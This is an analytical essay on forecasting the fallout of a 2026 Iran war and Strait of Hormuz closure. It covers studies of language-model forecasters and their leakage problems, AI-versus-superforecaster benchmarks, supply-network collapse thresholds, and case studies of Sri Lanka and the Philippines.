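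Some systems estimate current hunger. Giulia Martini and colleagues, many of them at the World Food Programme, reported in *Nature Food* in 2022 that models using data on food prices, conflict, weather and the economy could explain up to 81 per cent of the variation between regions in how many people ate too little. Such estimates are useful where surveys are impossible. They are less useful for predicting the effect of a new shock, since a model can explain most of the difference between Yemen and Ghana without predicting how either will change after a war.

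Training all these models also requires reliable assessments. Much of the past data comes from the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, an American government programme that went offline for months in 2025 after the government froze foreign aid. The gaps that make the 2025 and 2026 hunger counts hard to compare also make the models harder to train and test.

### Why past wars cannot test a language model

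Language models learn from text that includes histories of wars fought before their training ended. If someone asks a model to act as an analyst in October 1973 and predict the price of oil in January, it can answer $11.65 a barrel because it has read about the embargo. This flaw, in which the forecaster already has information about the outcome, is called leakage.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites research which found that models told to do this forecast differently from models that lack the knowledge. Web search can also give the model later information, because a search for news from before an event may return pages written after it. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents kept estimating economic statistics for five days after publication,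 and their estimates moved straight to the published figures.

Leakage also affects comparisons of AI with human experts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, rejects papers that claim superforecaster performance from questions that had already resolved, because many of them admit to leakage. In a fair test, the event happens after the model's training ended, and the model sees only news from before the event. Very few wars qualify. The Iran war was a clean test for the models of early 2026, but later models may have learned how its first months went, so researchers cannot simply repeat the test with each better model.

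### The first week of the 2026 war

Li and colleagues tested five models on the start of the war: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. They chose eleven dated moments between 27 February and 6 March, partly by interviewing five people in the Middle East about the events they remembered most. They wrote three to five questions for each moment, 42 in all, and gave the models articles that twelve news outlets had published between 1 February and that moment. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and when it became too long, the program dropped the oldest articles.

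The models answered each question separately and ended each answer with a probability, which two researchers recorded by hand. Li and colleagues allowed at least a week for each event to happen. They scored each answer as 1 minus the gap between the probability and the outcome, so 1 is perfect and a forecaster who always answered 50 per cent would get 0.5.

| Subject | Questions | Average score |
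|---|---|---|
| Outbreak and first retaliation | 13 | 0.74 |
| Spread to other countries | 13 | 0.67 |
| Economic shocks | 9 | 0.79 |
| Politics and leadership in Iran | 7 | 0.67 |
| All | 42 | 0.72 |

The economic questions concerned attacks on a refinery and a tanker on 1 March and Qatar's halt to gas production on 2 March. The models averaged 0.73 on the questions about the attacks. They did well on whether the American navy would escort ships (0.84) but badly on whether international forces would (0.34). They averaged 0.85 on the four questions about Qatar: whether gas shortages could follow in Europe or Asia, whether gas prices would rise significantly, whether attackers might target other energy sites in the Gulf, and whether importers would look for other suppliers.

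All four happened, and any reader of that week's news would have expected most of them. Someone who answered 90 per cent each time would have scored 0.90, more than the models did. The models may therefore have scored higher on economics because the questions were easier. None of the nine questions covered how much supply would be lost, how far prices would rise or how long the disruption would last.

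The models' reasoning was better evidence of understanding than their scores were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out that insurers could close the strait by cancelling cover, even if nobody blocked it, which is close to what first kept tankers away. GPT-5.4 predicted that Europe and Asia would bid against each other for gas and that poorer buyers in South and South-East Asia would run short first. Both explanations follow several steps from an attack to its distant effects. However, the supplied articles may have contained the same arguments, and the study did not check which ones the models had produced on their own.

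The models did less well at forecasting the main event. In an answer for 28 February, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the chance of a full closure of the strait at 20 to 35 per cent, and GPT-5.4 also considered it less likely than limited disruption. Traders on Polymarket put the chance of a closure at 72 per cent that day. The market may have defined a closure more loosely, but tanker traffic collapsed within days.

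The scoring rule makes the models hard to compare. If a model estimates that an event has a 70 per cent chance, its expected score is 0.58 if it reports 70 per cent and 0.70 if it reports 100 per cent. Unlike the Brier score, the rule rewards overconfidence. GPT-5.4 scored lowest, at 0.63, and tended to give more cautious probabilities than the other models, which scored between 0.73 and 0.75 overall. Li and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style affect the scores, and they treat the scores as secondary to the written reasoning.

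Some later news also seems to have reached the model. When Li and colleagues asked on 28 February whether Iran would retaliate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned that Iran had already hit American bases in several Gulf states and that Mojtaba Khamenei had succeeded his father, a succession the study dates to 3 March. The later news may have got in because news sites often update articles without changing the original date. The model's 95 per cent estimate for retaliation was therefore partly based on news of what had already happened, and other answers may have the same problem.

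Li and colleagues also asked the models at each moment how and when the war would end, but did not score the answers. Early on, the models predicted that fighting would ease within one to eight weeks. By 6 March, GPT-5.4 predicted a first real easing in two to four weeks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 a formal framework in six to twelve, and Gemini 3.1 Flash an end to hostilities in three to six months. The temporary ceasefire came about five and a half weeks into the war, four and a half weeks after these forecasts, and the June deal followed some ten weeks later. These were reasonable forecasts, although fighting resumed in July. Li and colleagues did not ask directly when the strait would reopen, which was a separate question from when the war would end and caused most of the error in the EIA's oil forecasts.

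### Economic statistics in real time

Zhao and colleagues ran a longer test on sixteen American statistics, including GDP, inflation, unemployment, retail sales and house building. Four models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3) estimated each figure every hour in the weeks before its publication. The test covered figures published from December 2025 to early May 2026, which included the first two months of the war. The researchers compared the models' estimates with the median forecast of economists surveyed by Bloomberg, estimates from five regional Federal Reserve banks, and a simple statistical model that predicts each series from its own past values.

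To combine sixteen statistics into one score, Zhao and colleagues used the reaction of the stock market. They define the surprise in a statistic as the published figure minus the Bloomberg forecast, divided by the typical size of past surprises. From past data they estimated how much a surprise of one unit in each statistic moves American share prices between five minutes before and thirty minutes after publication. A model's estimate then implies a share price movement, which they compared with the actual one:

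score = (economists' squared errors − model's squared errors) ÷ (economists' squared errors + model's squared errors)

The economists' forecast implies no surprise, so it predicts no movement in shares. If a model's estimate implies a fall of 0.4 per cent and shares fall by 0.3 per cent, the squared errors are 0.09 for the economists and 0.01 for the model. The score is then 0.8, where zero would mean that the two forecasts were equally accurate.

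GPT-5 scored 0.004, a tie with the economists, and the other models scored below zero. They beat the economists on production and housing but did worse on consumer prices and spending. Inflation, retail sales and the Federal Reserve's preferred price index account for 87 per cent of the average model's shortfall. Shares also move for other reasons in those thirty-five minutes, which adds similar errors for the models and the economists and pulls every score towards zero. A tie on this measure is therefore weaker evidence of equal skill than a tie on forecasts of the figures themselves.

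In a second test, the program placed a hypothetical $1 bet on each model's latest estimate every hour, using prices from Polymarket. Three of the four models beat the Atlanta Fed on GDP, and the best one beat the Chicago Fed on unemployment. On inflation, the Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg economists beat all four. The program placed 1,423 bets on GPT-5's GDP estimates in one period, but a single published figure decided them all, so they count as only one result.

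GPT-5's estimate of inflation for March 2026 shows how slowly a model can respond to a war. Oil prices had been rising since the end of February, but the estimate stayed around 2.7 per cent until 8 April, two days before the official figure was published. It then jumped to about 3 per cent, close to the published figure. Zhao and colleagues link the jump to two releases that day: data showing a larger fall than expected in American petrol stocks, and Federal Reserve minutes that warned of higher inflation. Both are plausible causes, but the model may have responded to something else it found online. Petrol prices had already been rising for weeks, and the Cleveland Fed's method automatically uses daily oil prices and weekly petrol prices.

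How people set up a model also matters. In July and August, Zhao and colleagues compared three setups of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model scored −0.080 on its own and −0.055 with added financial tools, which was not a significant improvement. A team in which one agent did the research and another independently checked it scored 0.020. Actual outcomes differed from the economists' forecast by 0.62 units on average. The lone model departed from that forecast by an average of 0.97 units and got the direction right 38 per cent of the time, while the team departed by 0.26 and got it right 54 per cent of the time. Most of the improvement seems to have come from staying closer to the economists' forecast, which would also help a forecaster reading alarming news about a war.

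### AI systems against superforecasters and markets

ForecastBench, a long-running comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how quickly AI forecasters have improved. It asks about events and data whose outcomes are not yet known. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected parity for November 2026. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines forecasts from several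 models.

The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024 and answered none of the same questions as the newest AI systems, so the institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty. It acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that a human baseline that isn't updated cannot support a claim of parity. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer.

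Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction platforms, and entrants can see the current market price, so they could simply copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, compared every entrant with that price in August. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price they had received. None reliably did better after allowing for the number of entrants, though the Cassi system and the superforecasters came close. This allowance is needed because, if every entrant had merely matched the price, about one in twenty would still have appeared to beat it by luck at the 5 per cent level.

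In Metaculus tournaments, people and bots answer the same new questions at the same time, so the baseline is not out of date. Each season, Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The score is based on the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the professionals did.

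| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Professionals significantly better? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, and Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* both report that the professionals were still slightly ahead of the bots, but by too little to distinguish from luck. The four best individual forecasters of the summer were all human. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the separate summer Metaculus Cup. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans, and he now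 works with an AI forecasting company.

The most dramatic claims about AI forecasting are also the weakest evidence. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. People whose programs lost money are less likely to talk about it at a conference.

None of these tests covers a chain of effects. According to Metaculus, the spring tournament had 297 scored questions and ran from 7 January to 15 April. It overlapped with the first weeks of the Iran war, but its headline result combines questions on every subject. Half of ForecastBench's design uses templates to turn data series into questions, such as whether a share price or an economic statistic will rise. A system can do well on such questions one at a time without being able to calculate how much a closed strait will raise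 the price of bread.

### What machines add to each link

The evidence now supports using the best AI systems to forecast how long a disruption will last, much as one would use a panel of good human forecasters. They are about as accurate on questions with a deadline and can answer far more of them. Where a liquid prediction market exists, its price is still at least as accurate, so AI systems are more useful for questions that no market covers, such as when a particular port will reopen. Even a good crowd can be wrong about timing, as Polymarket's traders were when they were too optimistic in April 2026.

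No one has tested how well machines estimate the volume of lost supply. A system that reads tanker positions, port notices and company statements in many languages could estimate losses faster than an analyst. But the EIA's estimates of lost output were already much better than its assumptions about how long the closure would last, so faster estimates would correct only a small part of the error.

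The 2025 studies of price models show at most a modest gain in predicting volatility a day ahead. No machine-learning model has been shown to estimate accurately the elasticity of demand in a severe shortage, or how much oil buyers will take from stocks. Estimates of both depend on a few past wars, and a neural network with millions of parameters has no more of those wars to train on than Kilian had for his VAR.

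For growth, inflation and hunger, the main gain is speed. Zhao and colleagues' models updated sixteen estimates every hour, while an official agency may publish a forecast four times a year. But frequent updates help only if they respond enough to new information. Li and colleagues cite research finding that language models usually revise their forecasts too little and inconsistently. GPT-5, for example, responded slowly to petrol prices.

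Breadth can also be misleading if many models make the same mistake. Suppose *n* forecasts each have a typical error of $20 a barrel and the correlation between their errors is *r*. Then

typical error of the average = 20 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

Averaging five independent forecasts reduces the typical error to about $9. If the correlation between them is 0.8, the error is still about $18, and averaging a thousand forecasts reduces it by less than another dollar. All five models scored 0.34 or less on a question from the first week of the war, whether Iran would withdraw from its commitments not to build nuclear weapons, which is a sign of such correlation. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than a team of just the best ten.

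One likely cause is that the models draw on the same sources. Those in Li and colleagues' study received the same articles from twelve outlets, which quoted the banks and officials that human analysts also read. If most commentary early in a war predicts $200 oil or a deal within weeks, a model may repeat it in a confident tone, and an analyst who consults five models may count one opinion five times. Zhao and colleagues ran three tests of whether models copy economists' forecasts and found no evidence that they do. But those tests covered regular monthly statistics, for which there is plenty of data. After a war starts, commentary makes up more of the available information.

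Researchers could test whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another without waiting for another war. Suppose a model gives a 30 per cent chance that a strait will close, and forecasts oil at $140 if it does and $75 if it does not. Its overall forecast should then be $94.50. If its overall forecast is instead $75, its forecasts contradict one another. Researchers could apply the same check to the chain from oil to diesel, fertiliser and food. Passing would not prove that the forecasts are accurate, but failing would show that the model is not forecasting the chain.

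## Why models fail when supply systems are near breaking point

Price models, trade models and language models are all built mostly on data from years in which nearly every delivery arrived. Those years are a fair guide to a much worse one if supply systems fail gradually. But a model can fit them very well and still not predict a sudden failure past a certain point. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) shows how such a failure can happen.

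### A small loss that stops production

In their model, each firm needs several custom-made inputs and has several possible suppliers for each. Every supply link works with probability *x*, which falls when, for example, credit tightens or ports become congested. A firm can produce only if it gets each input from at least one supplier that can itself produce, and the same condition applies to those suppliers, all the way up the chain.

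Suppose there are two inputs with two suppliers each, and let *r* be the chance that a supplier can produce. Any one supplier delivers with probability *xr*, so both fail with probability (1 − *xr*)². In a very long chain a firm is in the same position as its suppliers, so its own chance of producing is also *r*:

*r* = (1 − (1 − *xr*)²)²

Zero always solves this equation. Substituting *y* for *xr* gives any other solutions, which satisfy *x* = 1 ÷ (*y*(2 − *y*)²). The smallest possible *x* for these solutions is 27/32, or about 0.844, where *y* is 2/3 and *r* is 64/81, or about 79 per cent. For any smaller *x*, zero is the only solution. This agrees with the paper, in which output in this case jumps from zero to more than 70 per cent at the threshold.

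The table gives the share of firms that can produce. In the last column, firms buy on an open market, where they can order from any supplier that is working.

| Chance that a link works | Very long chain | Ten stages | Open market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| 0.90 | 96.6% | 96.6% | 98.0% |
| 0.85 | 86.3% | 87.5% | 95.6% |
| 0.84 | 0% | 83.4% | 94.9% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 41.7% | 92.2% |
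| 0.75 | 0% | 0% | 87.9% |

The collapse at 0.84 requires a chain of about fifty stages. Real chains are shorter, although when Toyota mapped its suppliers after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, it had listed 400,000 items and reached the tenth level without finishing. With ten stages, output falls steeply rather than suddenly, from 87.5 per cent to almost nothing as *x* goes from 0.85 to 0.75.

Most crude oil and wheat trades on open markets, which remove the threshold. The model applies better to a refinery that needs one grade of crude, or to an island that depends on two fuel terminals.

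A supply network may also move towards its breaking point over time. Each firm bears the full cost of making its own supply links more reliable but shares the benefit with its customers, so firms invest too little. Elliott and colleagues find that networks of middling productivity end up at the breaking point, a position no central planner would choose. After a shock, firms may need several quarters to build new links.

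### What ordinary years can show

If links work 95 per cent of the time in a good month and 90 per cent in a bad one, output in the bad month is 2.8 points lower in the long chain and 1.5 points lower in the open market. Normal swings in demand could easily hide the difference. A forecaster who extended the long chain's trend in a straight line to the point where links work 84 per cent of the time would predict output of 93 per cent, but actual output would be zero.

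Isolated accidents reveal little more, because the network absorbs them. Germany's 2022 gas debate was similarly hard to settle because small past losses were a poor guide to the effects of a large one. The threshold is 0.84 when firms have two suppliers for each input and about 0.65 when they have three, so a war that removes the third supplier raises the threshold just as the remaining links become less reliable.

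Past wars are too few to give a reliable estimate of the chance of collapse. None of the five since 1973 caused a general collapse of world energy or food supply. Even if they were independent and alike, a chance of collapse as high as 45 per cent in each war would be consistent with that record at the usual 5 per cent level. They were not alike, since only the last one closed the Strait of Hormuz.

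### Small firms that matter

*Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) used Hungarian value-added tax data to map who supplies whom among 91,595 firms, then simulated the failure of each one. For 99.8 per cent of firms, failure affected less than 1 per cent of national output, but 32 firms could each disrupt about 23 per cent.

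These 32 firms could not be identified by size. About a third were on the list only because they supplied something essential to the others. Only 20 of the 32 riskiest firms of 2016 were still on the list in 2017.

*Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (2023), by Diem and colleagues, covers 243,399 Hungarian firms. It simulates an 18 per cent cut in the output of Hungary's electronic component makers in three ways: evenly across all of them, by closing one firm, and by cutting another firm's output by 59 per cent. An industry-level model would treat these as the same shock, but they affect very different industries. In a scenario based on the pandemic, the study finds that industry-level data can misjudge losses by up to 37 per cent. The general equilibrium models that economists use for wars normally rely on industry-level data.

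The 23 per cent figure comes from a simulation that leaves out imports and assumes nobody fully replaces the failed firm. Evidence from actual disasters is more mixed. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026) cites research on the 2011 earthquake which found that American factories of Japanese companies could hardly replace Japanese parts. It also cites a simulation of nearly a million firms in which indirect losses were more than 100 times the direct ones. But the economist Vasco Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the disaster lowered Japan's growth by only about half a percentage point in the following year. A disaster can therefore severely damage particular supply chains while causing only a modest national loss.

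### Shocks that arrive together

Before the 2026 war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz. Suppose a pipeline could carry 5 million of them instead. Closing only the strait would block 15 million barrels a day, closing only the pipeline would block none, and closing both would block all 20 million. A forecaster who estimated each loss separately and added them would underestimate the combined loss by 5 million barrels a day. In September 2026, attacks stopped the Saudi pipeline while the strait was partly blocked.

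*Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner, 2026) looks for cases among 86,385 firms in Ecuador where two firms failing together cause a larger loss than their separate failures combined. In the network around the country's shrimp and seafood industry, output falls by 6.5 per cent if the largest cargo handler fails and by 0.2 per cent if a much smaller rival fails. If both fail, output falls by 35 per cent, because customers of one can no longer turn to the other. For the most extreme pair of firms in the national network, the separate losses add up to 0.36 per cent and the joint loss is 94 per cent.

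Such pairs are rare. Out of two million random pairs, only 0.14 per cent did more than four times the damage of the two separate failures, and none caused a severe national disruption. The average loss from a joint failure was just 0.71 per cent higher than the sum of the two separate losses. Data on random accidents would therefore make the danger look negligible, but in a war one missile campaign or one insurer's decision can stop neighbouring ports together. Fialkowski and colleagues leave out prices, imports and stocks, and describe their estimated losses as an upper bound that might take months to develop.

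### Governments and forecasts that change the outcome

Most models either hold government policy fixed or assume that it will follow past patterns, but in a crisis, governments change policy in response to the shortage. Export bans have repeatedly made grain price rises worse, and in 2026 South Korea limited its exports of jet fuel to the previous year's level. Such measures protect one country's supply by limiting what its customers can buy. The economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another. For example, elasticities measured in years of free trade may not hold when governments restrict exports.

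Published forecasts can change the outcome too. Suppose a country has a 40 per cent chance of a fuel shortage if nobody warns it, and its government buys reserves in response to warnings. If each percentage point in the published forecast lowers the true chance by 0.3 points, a forecast of 40 per cent reduces the chance to 28 per cent, which makes the forecast too high. A forecast of about 31 per cent would stay correct after publication. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecaster who knows how people will react can, under fairly general conditions, find such a figure.

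Panic buying can empty filling stations even when every tanker arrives on time. In a hypothetical country with a million cars that each burn 4 litres a day, a warning might lead every driver to top up a half-empty 50-litre tank. They would buy 25 million extra litres, more than six days' normal sales. A forecast of shortage or a forecast of calm could each come true if enough people believed it.

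Warnings are also hard to score, because a warning that leads a government to prevent a shortage looks like a false alarm. It would be fairer to ask for two forecasts, one assuming the government acts and one assuming it doesn't, although only one could be checked.

### Sri Lanka and the Philippines

A small world shortage can be severe for the poorest buyers. Suppose rich countries use 80 per cent of a fuel with a demand elasticity of 0.05, and poor countries use the rest with an elasticity of 0.2. If the world loses 4 per cent of supply, the price rises by 50 per cent. Rich countries cut their use by 2.5 per cent and poor countries by 10 per cent.

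Most of the causes of Sri Lanka's economic emergency in 2022 were older than the war in Ukraine. The government had cut taxes heavily in 2019, the pandemic had stopped tourism, and the 2021 fertiliser ban had damaged the rice harvest. Early in 2022 the country had about $2 billion in reserves, much of it not freely usable, and owed about $7 billion in foreign debt payments that year. It stopped paying most of its foreign debt in April, and in late June it suspended fuel sales to private drivers for two weeks. The economy shrank by more than 7 per cent in 2022.

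The war made this worse by raising fuel prices and keeping away Russian and Ukrainian tourists. Sri Lanka spent about $3.7 billion on imported fuel in 2021. Even if the war had raised that bill by a third, the extra cost would have been about $1.2 billion, far less than the debt payments. Sri Lanka was therefore likely to default in 2022 without the war, though the default might have come later and done less harm.

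In December 2021, two months before Russia invaded Ukraine, the rating agency Fitch cut Sri Lanka to CC, a grade that means default is probable. Fitch based its warning on the country's debts and reserves, which the war models did not include. No one could have used the rating to forecast that protesters would drive out the president.

The war was much more clearly the cause in the Philippines, which bought 98 per cent of its oil from the Middle East. On 23 March 2026 the president's press officer said that the country faced a price disruption but not an oil crisis. The next day President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. declared a national energy emergency, the first by any country in response to the war.

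The warning signs in the Philippines were public. Fuel stocks had fallen from about 56 days' supply to 45 in the first three weeks of the war. At that rate they would have run out around 10 June, earlier than the 30 June date Marcos gave. But stocks were back to about 50 days by early April, after the government and oil companies had found diesel in Malaysia and crude in Russia. Import dependence alone would not have distinguished the Philippines either, because Kenya also bought all its oil from the Middle East.

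The emergency in the Philippines was mainly one of price. On 27 March police counted 425 closed filling stations out of 14,485, or about 3 per cent. A government research institute estimated that the crisis could push 1.3 to 3.1 million people into poverty. *P600B shields Phl from energy crisis* (Magsaysay, 2026) reports that in July Marcos put the government's relief measures at ₱600 billion, about $12 billion or roughly 2 per cent of GDP. The crisis was therefore expensive even though the supply system did not physically break down.

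Power cuts are harder to attribute to the war. In May dozens of power plants broke down and nearly two million people lost electricity for a few hours at a time. Expensive gas and coal may have contributed, but the grid had also been short of power in 2024, when there was no such war. Lelis (2026) reported in *DOE says persistent grid alerts resolved before Christmas* that two of the country's three main regions were still at risk of blackouts in September. Attributing all of these problems to the war would overstate its effect.

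Ethiopia came closer to a physical collapse of its fuel supply than the Philippines did, but without the same emergency label. Its daily diesel supply fell by about half, from 9.2 to 4.5 million litres, and deliveries to the Tigray region stopped. A test of the theory that counted declared emergencies would include the Philippines but could miss Ethiopia.

### The record of failed collapse forecasts

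Forecasts of collapse in large economies have usually been wrong. Germany replaced much of its Russian gas, for example, and oil did not reach $200 in 2026. One theoretical explanation is that many simulations of cascading failure leave out price changes, which let the buyers who need an input most outbid the others. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) compares an economy in which suppliers ration all customers equally with one in which prices can move, and finds that flexible prices generally reduce the loss.

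*Estimating the cascading global impacts of gas disruptions in Qatar* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of 163 countries to simulate a 30 per cent cut in Qatar's gas deliveries, with six producers outside the Gulf able to redirect their gas. When the limit on redirection rises from 10 to 20 per cent, losses in China, South Korea and the United States shrink by up to a factor of 100, but India's fall only modestly and Pakistan's do not fall at all. The model distributes gas to maximise world output and demand, which favours users with many links to other industries, whereas a real market favours those who can pay. In both cases, total output can recover while some countries go without gas.

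Forecasts of collapse can also do harm. Brooks argues that fear of a price spike stopped Western governments from blocking Russia's oil exports in 2022, and that the Iran war shows that such a blockade is feasible. He is right to consider the harm from excessive caution, but he wrote in June 2026, before the autumn price rise, and a blockade of Russia after the Hormuz closure would begin with much smaller oil stocks than one in 2022.

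### Telling resilience from luck

In the network model, small disruptions travel further as the network nears its failure threshold. If a local accident slightly lowers the chance that one stage of suppliers can produce, about 21 per cent of that drop passes to the next stage when links work 95 per cent of the time. The share is 46 per cent when links work 90 per cent of the time, 84 per cent when they work 85 per cent of the time, and 100 per cent at the threshold. If tax records showed small disruptions travelling further along supply chains than they used to, the system would probably be closer to failure, even if national output looked normal. This measurement would not locate the threshold, because a war also changes who can supply whom.

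Modellers can also simulate a crisis without the lucky events that limited price rises. In 2022 these included Russia's record wheat harvest, and in 2026 China's unexpectedly low oil imports and the quick restart of the Saudi pipeline. At the elasticity of 0.09 implied by prices in spring 2026, losing the pipeline's 5 million barrels a day for months would have raised oil prices by roughly another 50 per cent. Resilience probably explains the outcome if prices stay moderate in most of these simulations, but luck mattered more if removing any one event makes them soar.

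Both sides should also make specific predictions before the next disruption. Those who expect trade to make up for lost supply could state how large a loss it could not cover, and those who expect collapse could name the country, the product and the date. Otherwise, optimists can blame every shortage on bad domestic policy, and pessimists can claim that collapse was narrowly avoided whenever it doesn't happen.

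Oil stocks will provide an earlier test. If they grow as fast as the EIA expects in the first half of 2027, they will more than replace the oil the world drew from them between February and July 2026. A recovery that fast while the strait is still partly blocked would be good evidence that the system has adapted.
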